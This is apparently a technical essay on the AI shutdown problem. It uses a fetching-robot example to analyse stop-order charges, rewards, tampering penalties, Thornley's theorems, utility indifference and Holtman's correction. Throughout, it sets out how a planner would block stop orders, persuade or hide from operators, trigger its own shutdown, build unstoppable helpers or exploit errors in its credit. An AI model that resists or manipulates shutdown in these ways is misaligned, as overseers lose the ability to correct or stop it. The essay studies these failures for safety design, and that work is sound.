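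He describes the open problem as saying exactly what code should go into the intrinsic cost module to give strong reason to expect good behaviour from a machine that can still do difficult intellectual work. He thinks a solution probably exists, since people are sometimes kind, but he doesn't regard this as strong evidence. A kind machine might need something like a human childhood, for example. He admits that his reconstruction may not be what LeCun had in mind, and LeCun's later slides separate guardrails from drives. But a guardrail for obeying humans would still need some way to recognise an order, and a learned detector would have the same weakness.

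Roman Leventov, who had commented on a draft of the critique, replied that a modified version of the architecture might be alignable. He proposed an "altruism controller" that tracks how much social costs and self-serving costs each contribute to the machine's plans in different situations. If self-serving costs dominate a plan to an unusual degree, the controller makes the machine plan again at a higher level. He acknowledged that the controller could fail or the machine could tamper with it, and he thought the whole approach would need an enormous amount of new science.

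If an immutable cost module reads the internal representation of a world model that keeps learning, its input can change meaning while its formula stays the same. Leventov proposed slowing the world model's learning enough for people and safety tools to keep up, perhaps so much that little would change in five years. This would preserve the cost's meaning, but the machine would adapt much more slowly to anything new.

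The altruism controller might flag the fetching robot's plan to cut the stop signal, because the plan's only advantage is that it helps the robot finish its errand. But the same is true of the robot's plan to take the shorter corridor, and Leventov expects self-serving costs to dominate most low-level planning. To flag only the plan to cut the signal, the controller would have to recognise that tampering with a stop signal is unusual and taking a shortcut is not, and someone would still have to specify what counts as tampering.

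## What a charge or reward for obeying a stop order makes the planner do

So far, the fetching robot's stop signal has cut its power, leaving the robot nothing to decide once the signal arrived. A guardrail for obeying humans needs a decision to act on, so suppose the signal now carries an order that the robot can obey, ignore, or block before it arrives. *Human Control* (2023) likewise separates the machine's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. A guardrail aimed at that decision also changes what the robot does beforehand, because the planner can foresee how the robot will respond to the order.

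### A charge for running on

Let G be the charge for carrying on after receiving an order. The robot loses 10 if it obeys, because the item stays unfetched, and G if it ignores the order. It chooses the smaller loss, so an order makes it lose the smaller of 10 and G. It obeys when G exceeds 10.

Before any order comes, the planner expects to lose 0.2 × min(10, G) if it leaves the channel open and 1 if it blocks the channel. If it triggers the order, it loses 1 + min(10, G), which is never the smallest loss here.

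| Charge G | Response to an order | Cost of leaving the channel open | Cost of blocking | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores it | 0 | 1 | Leaves it open |
| 4 | Ignores it | 0.8 | 1 | Leaves it open |
| 7 | Ignores it | 1.4 | 1 | Blocks |
| 100 | Obeys it | 2 | 1 | Blocks |

With no charge, the robot ignores orders, so it has no reason to block them. With a charge of 100, it would obey any order it received, so it blocks them all. A charge between 5 and 10 is large enough to make the robot block orders but too small to make it obey any that got through. No value of G makes this robot both obey orders and leave the channel open.

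Raising G further changes nothing, because a robot that would obey never incurs the charge. It loses 10 from a stop order whether the charge is 11, a million, or infinite, as it effectively is under an absolute rule of obedience.

With a large charge, the robot blocks the order whenever p × S > e, just as it did when the signal cut the power. The charge does work if orders are rare enough or blocking is hard enough. If the chance of an order is 0.05, for example, the robot expects to lose only 0.5 by leaving the channel open, so it doesn't block the channel and obeys the few orders it gets. But a test in which the robot cannot reach the channel would be misleading. Raising G from 0 to 100 would make the robot go from ignoring every order to obeying every order, and the test would not show that it now has a reason to block them.

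Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, finds the same pattern in a different kind of machine, which learns what people want from their instructions. The machine has a one in ten chance of starting with a sign error in its reward function. In 5% of cases the error leads it to do 50 units of harm, which outweighs anything people can gain in the other cases. If designers hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown instruction, people can gain 0.9 on average. Carey then adds a path around the states in which shutdown is possible. The faulty machine takes that path, and the average outcome is a loss again.

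Setting a charge large enough to make the robot obey is a separate problem. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a utility that adds a shutdown term to a task term. They show that the shutdown term must depend on what the human has asked for, as G does, and must exceed anything the robot could gain on its task. If a shutdown would interrupt ten errands worth 10 each, G must exceed 100, and the number of errands a robot might have ahead of it has no limit. They propose ranking shutdown strictly above the task rather than giving it infinite weight, which would leave the robot unable to tell a good plan from a bad one. A large enough G and a strict ranking both govern how the robot responds to the instruction it has, so the fetching robot would still gain by affecting which instruction it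 gets.

### A reward for having stopped

If the trouble is that an order costs the robot 10, designers could pay it back. Keep G at 100 and give the robot a reward B for having obeyed, so that obeying costs 10 − B. The three first actions then cost:

- leave the channel open: 0.2 × (10 − B)
- block the order: 1
- trigger the order: 1 + (10 − B)

Blocking is the cheapest if B is below 5. Triggering is the cheapest if B is above 11.25, because the robot then does better by collecting the reward than by fetching the item. Only while B lies between 5 and 11.25 does the robot leave the channel alone, and with G at 100 it also obeys any order that comes. For a stake S, a chance p of an order and an effort e for either kind of interference, the band is

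S − e/p < B < S + e/(1 − p).

The range of rewards at which the planner neither blocks nor triggers a stop order extends further below the stake than above it, because an order is unlikely. Blocking lowers the chance of an order from 20% to zero, while triggering raises it from 20% to 100%.

In 2015, Soares and colleagues proved the general pattern for an agent that receives a constant utility for shutting down after a button press. The agent will give up utility to keep the button unpressed if the constant is too low, and to get it pressed if the constant is too high. With the fetching robot's numbers, their formula for the lower threshold gives a reward of exactly 5. The upper threshold would be 10 rather than 11.25, because their model counts the utility lost to manipulation only when nobody presses the button.

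The band has width only because interfering takes effort. If blocking and triggering each take an effort of 0.1, the band runs from 9.5 to 10.125. At 0.01 it runs from 9.95 to 10.0125, and as the effort approaches zero, the band narrows to a reward of exactly 10. More capable planners will presumably need less effort to interfere, so the designers' margin for error shrinks as the planner improves.

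Carey points out that the effort of dismantling a shutdown button could even be negative, since a machine might find a use for the button's parts or computing resources. Suppose the robot gains 0.1 by dismantling the receiver and loses 0.1 in effort by triggering the order. Then no reward B prevents both, because B must be at least 10.5 to stop the robot dismantling the receiver and at most 10.125 to stop it triggering the order.

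A constant reward also fails when stakes vary. Suppose the designers set the reward at 10 and then send the robot on an errand worth 20. The robot loses an expected 0.2 × (20 − 10) = 2 by leaving the channel open and only 1 by blocking it, so it blocks the channel. On an errand worth 3, the robot gains 10 − 3 − 1 = 6 by triggering the stop order and an expected 0.2 × (10 − 3) = 1.4 by leaving the channel alone, so it triggers the order. For the robot to leave the channel alone, the reward must be between 15 and 21.25 on the errand worth 20 and below 4.25 on the errand worth 3. With these effort penalties, no constant reward works for two errands whose values differ by more than 6.25.

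Stakes also vary within a single errand. LeCun was right that the robot has nothing to lose from a shutdown once it has delivered the item, so its stake is then zero. But if people can still stop it at that point, any reward above 1.25 gives it a reason to trigger the stop order. With a reward of 10, the robot would deliver the coffee and then immediately cause its own shutdown.

Rewarding a robot for obeying a stop order is mostly harmless if it can press its own button. Soares and colleagues worry about a robot that needs a person to send the order. People send stop orders when a machine does something alarming, so a large enough reward gives the robot a reason to do harm on purpose. Large rewards are also wasteful. In another of Carey's games, the designers set the reward for shutting down so high that the machine shuts down whether or not its reward function is faulty, and people get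 nothing from it.

The obvious repair is to replace the constant with a reward that tracks the stake exactly, which is the idea behind utility indifference.

### A penalty for tampering

Designers could instead remove the reward, keep G at 100, and add a penalty of 50 for cutting the signal. Cutting it now loses the robot 51, compared with 2 for leaving the channel open. If those are its only options, the robot leaves the signal alone and obeys when an order comes. The guardrail works in this setting, which is the strongest version of LeCun's case.

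A planner that searches over many actions has other ways to avoid a stop order. The efforts and chances in the last three rows below are illustrative.

| First action | Effort | Penalty | Chance of an order | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the channel open | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Cut the signal | 1 | 50 | 0 | 51 |
| Talk the operator out of it | 0.7 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| Stay out of the operator's sight | 0.6 | 0 | 0.08 | 1.4 |
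| Rush, so there is less time to order a stop | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

Without the penalty, the robot cut the signal because that lowered its score by only 1, less than any other way of avoiding the order. With the penalty, it talks to the operator instead. If the designers then penalise persuasion, the robot keeps out of sight, and if they penalise that, it hurries. Each penalty makes avoiding the order lower the score a little more, and the robot stops interfering once every method the penalties don't cover would lower its score by more than 2. This threshold is p × S, so it rises with the stake. For an errand worth 20, it is 4. The designers also have to notice each method before they can penalise it, and concealment is the hardest to notice.

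Some of these ways to avoid a stop order are also hard to forbid because people want the behavior. They want robots to be quick, and they want a robot that has seen an obstacle to tell the operator whose finger is on the button. Telling her lowers the chance of an order as surely as a lie would. Soares and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that takes extra care to build an obedient successor. This reassures its programmers and makes them less likely to press the button, but nobody would call it manipulation.

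They think adding penalties is the wrong approach. An agent that expects its programmers to change its goals still benefits if they believe its goals are already right, so a penalty for deception only gives it a reason to search for "exotic ways" of influencing them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. The robot's equivalent of the heating coil is the loss of 2 it still expects from leaving the channel open.

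*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives two reasons why training an agent to dislike tampering might fail. First, the aversion might be too narrow, covering only the methods seen in training. An agent that had learned not to block the button could still hide its behaviour, make threats, get other agents to block the button, or set up a decoy button. Second, the aversion might be too weak, so that an unusually good opportunity outweighs it. LeCun's design helps with the second problem, because engineers can compare a hardwired penalty with the largest stake they expect. It doesn't help with the first, because someone still has to define tampering.

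A penalty could apply to an effect instead of a list of methods. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi penalizes the agent for any change in whether the off switch would work, compared with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. This penalty covers cutting the switch's wire by any method. It doesn't cover persuading the operator not to use the switch, because the switch would still work. Nayebi adds a separate term for truthfulness, which the agent satisfies if every statement it makes is true, but it could still choose which truths to mention.

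Penalizing the robot for any change in the chance of a stop order, compared with doing nothing, would also cover persuasion. But it would penalize the robot just for setting out on its errand. Nobody sends a stop order to a robot that stays in its dock, so setting out raises the chance from 0 to 0.2.

Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can meet all five criteria of Soares and colleagues in every environment of a certain class. The result has limited bearing on LeCun's planner, because every environment in the class has an action that lets the agent permanently replace its own rewards with a higher constant, which LeCun's immutable cost module is supposed to prevent. Nayebi's own solution is a weighted sum of five terms, with deference to the human weighted above everything the task could offer, so combining the terms into one number does not itself cause the problem. In the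 one-step game for which Nayebi proves exact obedience, the agent can send messages and has three moves: acting without permission, waiting for the human or shutting itself off. The deference term accounts for all three, but the fetching robot's designers have no complete list of moves on which to base such a term.

### Thornley's theorem

The band around 10 depends on the example's numbers and on the planner adding up costs. Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, proves a more general result about agents that have preferences but need not add up costs. The agent has three possible actions. If it leaves the button alone, people press it with probability g. If the agent tries to prevent a press, the probability falls to f, and if it tries to cause one, the probability rises to h. For the robot, g is 0.2, f is 0 and h is 1. The actions affect nothing except these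 probabilities.

His First Theorem holds that an agent that prefers the outcome with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers the outcome with the button pressed will reliably try to cause it. He calls a probability distribution over possible courses of events a lottery, and he makes six assumptions:

1. Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which others are available.
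2. Backward Induction: it predicts what it would do at the next step in each case, and uses these predictions to choose now.
3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: it doesn't care whether it tried to manipulate the button, other things being equal.
4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between prospects that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
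5. Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
6. Better Chances: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

The proof starts from the second assumption, under which the agent treats each action as a gamble between the pressed and the unpressed outcome. The third and fourth assumptions imply that the value of each outcome doesn't depend on which action led to it. The sixth then implies that the agent picks the action most likely to lead to the outcome it prefers.

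A planner that works backwards through its options and minimises the expected value of one fixed cost automatically meets every assumption except the third, which depends on what the designers put into the cost function. Its preferences are transitive because it ranks plans by a single number, and the expected cost of a plan doesn't depend on what other plans are available. Designers add a tampering penalty to try to make the third assumption false.

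Some planners in LeCun's family would break the others, but this does little for shutdown. The simplest version of his loop scores one fixed sequence of actions and can't plan to react to an order, which violates Backward Induction. With G at 100, the best such plan that leaves the channel open is to give up the errand at a cost of 10, so blocking now lowers the cost by 9 instead of 1. LeCun's slides also allow planning for the worst case, which violates Better Chances. If blocking always works, a worst-case planner blocks even when the chance of an order is one in a million. If blocking might fail, the worst case is that the order gets through anyway, so the planner has no reason to spend effort on blocking until it finds a method it considers certain to work.

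Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent would rarely be indifferent to whether the button is pressed. It adds the assumption that the agent either prefers one of any two lotteries or regards them as equally good, as a planner with a single cost must. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers from 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts when the lengths are equal. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference and therefore a reason to prevent or cause a press. The constant reward of 10 failed for the same reason, since it could balance an errand worth 10 but not one worth 20 or 3.

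The Third Theorem drops the assumption that an agent can manipulate the button without giving anything up, which makes it the closest to the robot's situation. It concerns patience, meaning an agent's willingness to give up something now for more later. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If people are going to press the button before tomorrow's work, the agent would give up today's 50 facts to prevent this and get the 101. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice. Thornley considers impatient agents a promising idea, but an agent that won't give up anything now for a larger gain later isn't much use.

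This leaves open whether people can ensure that manipulating the button always loses the planner more than it gains. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, singles out the same condition. For the fetching robot, people would have to keep e above p × S for every route the search might find and every errand they might assign.

### Beliefs, requests and the ban on causing shutdown

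In June 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepted Thornley's proof but questioned how much it shows. The paper mainly challenges the third assumption. Thornley's agent chooses what to do about the button before anyone asks it to stop. The paper adds an earlier step in which a human may make a request, which the agent considers before acting. Its example is a dog that has picked up something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it than not, but when its owner says to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. On this view, the First Theorem describes only the dog's preference before the owner speaks.

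A request to stop could change the agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will prefer a course of events in which it complied to one in which it didn't. A machine that resists a routine shutdown might therefore still comply when people urgently warn it of a disaster, but the order the fetching robot is blocking is routine.

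A planner with a fixed cost function can make some use of the evidence in a stop order. Suppose a robot's cost function includes a charge of 100 for hitting someone, and an order means there is a 15% chance that carrying on will do so. Carrying on then has an expected cost of 15, so the robot would stop even if G were zero. It would also keep the channel open, because listening and stopping has an expected cost of 2, while blocking the channel and facing the same dangers unwarned has an expected cost of 1 + 0.2 × 15, or 4. If G is 100, an order that means a 5% chance of a collision is enough to remove the robot's reason to block the channel.

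The robot will try to receive stop orders that carry useful warnings, but only if the warnings are about something its cost function counts. A planner with a fixed cost function still can't treat an order as evidence that the function itself is wrong. The paper's example of an agent that learns from requests is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Unlike LeCun's design, it makes the machine uncertain about what people want.

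Respect for requests fits into a single cost function more easily, since the cost can depend on what people have asked and how the robot responded. But this term is then either the charge G or a tampering penalty that begins when the request arrives, and a planner that foresees the request has a reason to avoid receiving it. Similarly, a dog that knows it always drops things when told to has a reason to eat them out of sight. To prevent such avoidance, the cost function must also count avoiding a request as disrespect, and its designers again have to specify what counts as avoiding one.

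The paper also revises the problem to require that an agent shut down on request in the circumstances that matter, not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. This version no longer forbids the agent from causing a shutdown request, because an agent whose actions would lead to a catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it.

The upper limit of 11.25 on the reward still applies here, because the requirement of competence also imposes it. If designers set B at 1,000 to avoid worrying about the stake, the robot triggers the order and fetches nothing, so it fails that requirement. A machine that does this can pass only if its designers wanted it to stop all along, as *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes.

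The paper's actual reason for the change is narrower, and a scalar cost can accommodate it. If the cost function charges 10,000 for a catastrophe and the robot sees a 1% chance that carrying on will cause one, it expects a cost of 100 from carrying on and 11 from triggering the order, so it triggers the order. There is no good reason to forbid this. Designers would have to charge for the catastrophe rather than reward the robot for being stopped in a dangerous situation, because a large enough reward would make it worthwhile for the robot to create a danger. Even then, the charge works only when the robot foresees the catastrophe. If its world model misses the danger, the robot still has a stake of 10 in the errand, and it blocks the order from the person who has seen the danger.

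## The case for making the planner indifferent to shutdown

Utility indifference replaces a constant reward for stopping with one equal to the score the planner would expect to lose by stopping its current errand. When a stop order comes, the planner receives the score it would have expected without the order, so it neither gains nor loses by stopping.

### The compensating credit

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making an AI indifferent to shutdown five years before he worked on the shutdown problem with Soares and colleagues. He imagined a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An AI that wanted to survive would have to seize the detonator or the person before it defected. If it didn't care about the explosion, it would skip that step, because the step would only make its plan more likely to fail. It might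 still defect, but the person could then destroy it.

The method requires access to the AI's utility function, but not an understanding of what goals it encodes. Armstrong considers all possible worlds that share the same history up to some event, such as a measurement that sets off the explosives. He adjusts the utility of each world where the event happens by subtracting the average utility of the worlds where it happens and adding the average utility of the worlds where it doesn't. This makes the two averages equal, so the probability of the event doesn't affect the AI's decisions before it. The method suits LeCun's planner because engineers can add this correction to its explicit cost function.

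Soares and colleagues wrote the correction for their three-step model. Let U_N be the normal utility function and U_S one that rewards shutting down. After a first action a, the agent's utility is

U = U_N if no order comes, and U = U_S + f(a) if one does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | no order; a] − E[U_S | order; a].

In terms of cost, designers subtract the same number instead of adding it:

C = C_N if no order comes, and C = C_S − f(a) if one does, where

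f(a) = E[C_S | order; a] − E[C_N | no order; a].

Suppose the fetching robot still faces a charge of 100 for running on after an order. Leaving effort aside, C_S is 10 if it obeys and 100 if it doesn't, and C_N is 0. The robot will obey, so the credit f is 10 − 0 = 10, which equals its stake. The credit doesn't depend on what the robot does after the order, so the robot compares 10 − 10 = 0 for stopping with 100 − 10 = 90 for running on, and stops.

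| First action | Effort | Further cost if an order comes | Further cost if none comes | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the signal alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut off the signal | 1 | cannot happen | 0 | 1 |
| Trigger the order | 1 | 0 | cannot happen | 1 |

The robot now loses 1 unit of utility and gains nothing if it either cuts the signal or triggers the shutdown order. The credit rises to 20 on an errand worth 20 and falls to 3 on one worth 3. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, the credit is zero, so it has no reason to switch itself off afterward. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with this utility function won't give up any normal utility just to change the chance of a shutdown order.

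The credit must change with the agent's prospects. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery has a lot to lose from shutdown. When the agent acts over many steps, designers therefore need a separate credit for every history it might go through, and a planner like LeCun's would have to recalculate the credit each time it replans.

### Planning as if nobody will send an order

Before any order arrives, the compensated agent acts exactly like a normal agent that is certain no order will come. This follows from the same proof and has some bad consequences.

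Suppose the robot's receiver breaks and repairing it would lower the robot's score by 0.1. The robot expects the same score whether or not an order can reach it, so it won't make the repair, and it wouldn't give up any score to tell its operator either. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, sets three aims for the construction, the first being that the AI should have an incentive to preserve the switch. The 2015 formula doesn't meet this aim, because it removes the robot's reason to break the switch but gives it no reason to keep the switch working.

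The robot also ignores damage that a shutdown would cause. Suppose it can reach the storeroom by a ladder or a ramp. The ladder (plan A) adds no penalty, but if someone halts the robot midway, it falls and does damage equal to a penalty of 50. The ramp (plan B) adds a penalty of 1 and is safe to halt on.

| Plan | Cost without an order | Cost with an order, before credit | Credit | Expected cost |
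|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ladder | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| B: ramp | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

A robot with no credit and no way to interfere would have an expected loss of 0.2 × 60 = 12 on the ladder and 3 on the ramp, so it would take the ramp. The compensated robot takes the ladder, because the credit grows by exactly the amount of the damage. The designers included the damage in the cost function, but it doesn't affect this robot's choice, and wouldn't even if it were 50,000.

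According to Thornley's Second Theorem, a useful agent can rarely be indifferent to the button. His fact-finding agent, for instance, prefers more facts to fewer in a short life as well as in a long one. The compensated agent gets around the theorem because, with the credit, it gives up the preference about short lives when it chooses its early actions. It can be indifferent in every case because it no longer plans for what happens if it is shut down.

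The same thing happens when the planner builds helpers. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the button, but it won't if doing so is even slightly inconvenient. If a stop receiver adds 0.1 to the cost of each helper, the agent builds every helper without one. Everitt, Lea and Hutter point out in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) that such helpers may keep running after the original agent has shut down, and may build more helpers.

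Indifference also doesn't prevent interference that is useful for some other reason. Carey tests this with his machine whose reward function may be faulty, setting its reward for shutting down equal to the reward it would expect once it has reached the point where people can stop it. If bypassing that point would reduce the machine's reward by a trivial amount, it doesn't bypass it, and people can stop it. If bypassing it would increase the reward by a trivial amount, the faulty machine does so, and no instructions that people could give would then make the average outcome positive.

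He considers raising the reward to match what the machine would get by avoiding shutdown. The options are then equal, and the theory no longer determines which one the machine picks. Designers could tell it to break ties by deferring to people. But it would face a tie whenever it was able to shut down, so it would always defer, and giving it autonomy would have little point.

### Arranging for convenient news

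The term E[C_N | no order; a] is the cost the planner expects when no order comes. If orders tend to come when things go badly, the cases without an order tend to be those where things go well, and a planner can exploit this.

In the 2015 counterexample, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The credit raises the value of the pressed case to 10 as well, so the agent expects 10 either way and builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", a phrase they borrow from the philosopher David Lewis.

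The fetching robot could do the same. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the storeroom has run out of the item, so the robot expects to lose 3. For an effort of 1, it can arrange to be sent a stop order whenever the item is out of stock. When no order comes, the item is in stock, so the robot expects to lose only the 1. It therefore spends effort to bring about its own shutdown, although it gains nothing from the shutdown itself.

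An agent with this formula would also have an incentive to remove anything that stops it after good news. If people would shut it down on seeing it obtain something its flawed utility function rates very highly, it has an incentive to change those people. If it can't press its own shutdown button, it may commit itself to doing something destructive whenever things turn out worse than it expected, so that someone presses the button for it.

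Armstrong's original version compares only worlds with the same history up to the event, so the coin would have landed the same way in all of them. But he recommends an event like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant. An AI that became certain of the outcome in advance would have to divide zero by zero to average over worlds with no chance of happening. A person's stop order is a poor substitute, because people send orders for reasons, and a planner can often predict them. The fetching robot has the same problem as soon as it considers triggering the order, since no cases without an order remain. The figure of 1 in the table assumes that the robot can still work out what it would have expected if the trigger had failed.

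### Holtman's car factory

Holtman's 2019 construction changes when and from where the agent calculates the credit. He simulates an agent that runs a car factory and predicts its small world perfectly. In each step, it can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby people to press a button earlier or later. A petrol car earns it 2 before the press and −2 afterwards, and an electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of the sixth step. Without a correction, the agent spends much of its time lobbying to delay the press.

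His correction is

f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x),

where x is the state at the moment someone has just pressed the button. V_N is what an agent with the normal rewards would go on to earn from there, and V_S is what an agent with the rewards that apply after the press would earn. The calculation doesn't go back to the earlier action or condition on an order that might have had no chance of coming, so the division by zero disappears. With this correction the agent stops lobbying at every level of lobbying power he tried.

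An indifferent planner also has no reason to choose actions for their effect on whether the button is pressed. Holtman offered his agents a gamble that would either double one step's output or reduce it to nothing, and an arm pressed the button if they lost. Agents with corrections modelled on the 2015 formula took the gamble even with a 30% chance of winning. His own agent declined it when the chance was below 50%, the point at which a double-or-nothing bet is fair.

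He proves that the agent acts exactly like one with only the normal rewards before the press, and exactly like one with only the post-press rewards after it. The proof assumes that the agent can always keep its reward function intact, that the rewards don't depend on which reward function is stored in its computer, and that nothing in the physical world reacts to which one is stored there. A refined version needs only an assumption like the first, which LeCun's immutable cost module would satisfy if it really is immutable.

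These results cover the first and fifth of the five criteria. To meet the criteria that the agent neither prevent nor cause the shutdown order, Holtman relies on engineers to ensure that interfering leaves the agent worse off. His simulation showed the same brittleness that Carey found: the agent left the button alone if tampering cut that step's output by 1%, but pressed or disabled it if tampering raised output by 1%.

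He suggests that an operations centre regularly send the agent signed messages permitting it to keep its normal objective. If the messages stop, the agent acts as if the shutdown button had been pressed. To prevent a shutdown, it would have to forge the messages or steal the signing key. This also handles the broken receiver better than the credit does. The robot still wouldn't spend resources on a repair, but it would stop if it couldn't receive the messages.

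To make the agent preserve its ability to shut down well, Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 for any state from which an agent with the post-press rewards couldn't reach a minimum score. With this penalty, the agent gave up one car to save the equipment it would need for electric cars after the press, which it wouldn't do without the penalty. A similar penalty could keep the fetching robot off the ladder, if the designers set the minimum score so that a fall counts as failure.

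The penalty applies to helpers only to the extent that the post-press rewards measure what they do. It stops the agent from building an unstoppable production line for petrol cars, but not one for petrol engines, because the rewards count only finished cars. In such cases, Holtman expects advanced agents to usually prefer helpers they can stop and reassign, because the agents' plans may change. This is plausible for a long-lived agent in an unpredictable world, but he doesn't prove it.

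Indifference to shutdown makes some waste unavoidable. In one run, the agent could predict when the stop button would be pressed, but it still gave up a step of production just beforehand to build a better petrol line that it never used. Holtman accepts this waste for the sake of safety. The benefit is that the agent is indifferent to how long people take to notice a problem, argue about it and decide.

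### When indifference leaves people in control

*Human Control*, by Carey and Tom Everitt (2023), examines when indifference is enough. It defines a three-part standard called shutdown instructability. The agent is obedient if it shuts down whenever a person asks. It ensures vigilance if the person always requests shutdown when, given what they know, carrying on would be worse than stopping. It is cautious if people lose nothing on average by shutting it down, which rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable. If an agent meets all three conditions, people do at least as well on average as they would under a neutral baseline.

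Weak shutdown instructability keeps the requirements of vigilance and caution but relaxes obedience. The agent must stop after any request that arises under its policy, but it may be disposed to ignore requests that never arise. If an operator only orders stops on weekdays, a robot that would ignore a Sunday order can still meet this condition. The condition therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot will stop if people change their minds about when they want to stop it.

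Utility indifference, combined with a large enough penalty for running on, gives only the weak version, and only under four conditions:

1. Whatever the agent does when it plans for no order also leaves the person vigilant.
2. It also leaves the agent able to obey later, and able to stop its helpers.
3. Under every policy, there is some chance of an order and some chance of none.
4. Under every policy, people lose nothing on average by a shutdown.

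The fetching robot can break all of them. It breaks the first if it misleads its operator to save time, and the second if it builds helpers without receivers. It breaks the third if it can reliably cut the signal or trigger the order, and the fourth if its fall from the ladder would hurt enough people. The result is best read as a list of things designers have to secure by other means, because indifference doesn't give the planner a reason to secure them.

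The paper also examines Jessica Taylor's alternative, causal indifference. The planner scores each plan in two imagined cases, one where a person sends an order and one where nobody does. The weights on the two cases are fixed in advance, and the planner's actions can't shift them, so it gains nothing by influencing whether the order is sent. With equal weights, the ladder scores 0 + 60 = 60 and the ramp 1 + 11 = 12, so the robot takes the ramp, which has the lower score. If the charge of 100 applies to any order that a person sends, including one the robot fails to hear, the robot would also accept an extra 0.1 to repair its receiver.

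Causal indifference avoids the worst failures of the 2015 formula, and it can achieve full shutdown instructability if some obedient policy exists. But it also requires the resulting plan to be cautious and keep the operator vigilant. In the paper's counterexample, an operator is equally likely to want the agent running or stopped, and the agent earns a small bonus for an action that can also keep the operator from asking for a stop. Both kinds of indifferent agent take the bonus and then obey whatever instruction they receive. People end up with −1/4 on average, when shutting the agent down would have given them 0. This happens because indifference removes the agents' incentive to avoid shutdown without giving them one to keep the operator well informed.

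### Calculating the credit at run time

To calculate the credit, a planner that has just received a stop order must estimate the cost of carrying on. It then stops, so it can't check the estimate, and there is no actual cost to store for LeCun's critic, which learns from stored costs. The critic would have to learn from uninterrupted runs, and unusual runs would be underrepresented among them because people tend to interrupt those.

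A wrong credit has the same effect as a badly chosen constant reward. The fetching robot's correct credit is 10. As with the constant reward, the robot cuts the signal if the credit is below 5 and triggers the order if the credit is above 11.25, so the credit can be at most 5 too low or 1.25 too high.

These margins don't grow with the value of the errand, so on an errand worth 1,000, the credit can be at most 0.5% too low or 0.125% too high.

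Before introducing his correction, Holtman tried to balance the incentives by hand in simulation, by changing the reward for an electric car after the button press. At exactly 2 the agent didn't lobby, but at 1.5 it lobbied for a later press and at 2.5 for an earlier one. In another run he gave the agent only 90% of the correct credit. The agent still counted enough of the loss from a bad shutdown to avoid building an unstoppable production line, but it also began to lobby a little for delay. No such compromise works for the fetching robot, because taking the ramp always lowers its score by at least 1, and it can cut the signal and take the ladder for a loss of 1.

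The robot stays indifferent if it makes the same mistake in estimating the errand and the credit, as it would if it wrongly believed that the item was in the storeroom. The dangerous errors are those that the planner can foresee when it chooses its first action. They are likely if search estimates the value of the errand but a quicker, cruder method sets the credit, such as a critic that must produce a number as soon as an order arrives. Even a critic that is accurate on average may not keep the robot indifferent. If the critic is exact everywhere except in one corridor, where its estimate is 2 too high, the robot gains by going there and triggering the order, as long as the detour reduces its reward by less than 1.

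A planner may even create the error. Holtman found that his agent could gain from a device that checks which reward function is in its computer and sabotages electric-car production if it finds only the post-press function. The device never goes off, because the real agent never carries that function alone. But V_S is an estimate for an imaginary agent that does, so the device lowers V_S, which raises the credit. Agents that could build the device built it and then lobbied for an earlier press.

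His refined correction removes this opportunity by making the imaginary agents look the same as the real one from outside. His other remedy was to shield the computer so that no device could read it, but he saw that this might fail with a less capable agent. If the agent's model of physics is slightly wrong, it may predict that a device can see through the shield, and that prediction alone would raise the credit. Engineers could hardwire the formula for the credit into LeCun's cost module, but its inputs would still come from a learned world model.

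## The case for keeping the planner uncertain about its objective

An indifferent planner has no reason to break or repair its off switch. A planner that is unsure what people want may have a reason to keep the switch working, because the person holding it might know better whether the plan is good. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea as a small game. It suggests a way to avoid the problem raised by co-author Russell's coffee argument, in which a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

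### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action worth U to a human, where U measures value instead of cost. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot wants to get her as much value as possible, and it moves first. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off (worth 0), or defer by announcing the action and waiting. If it defers, she either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.

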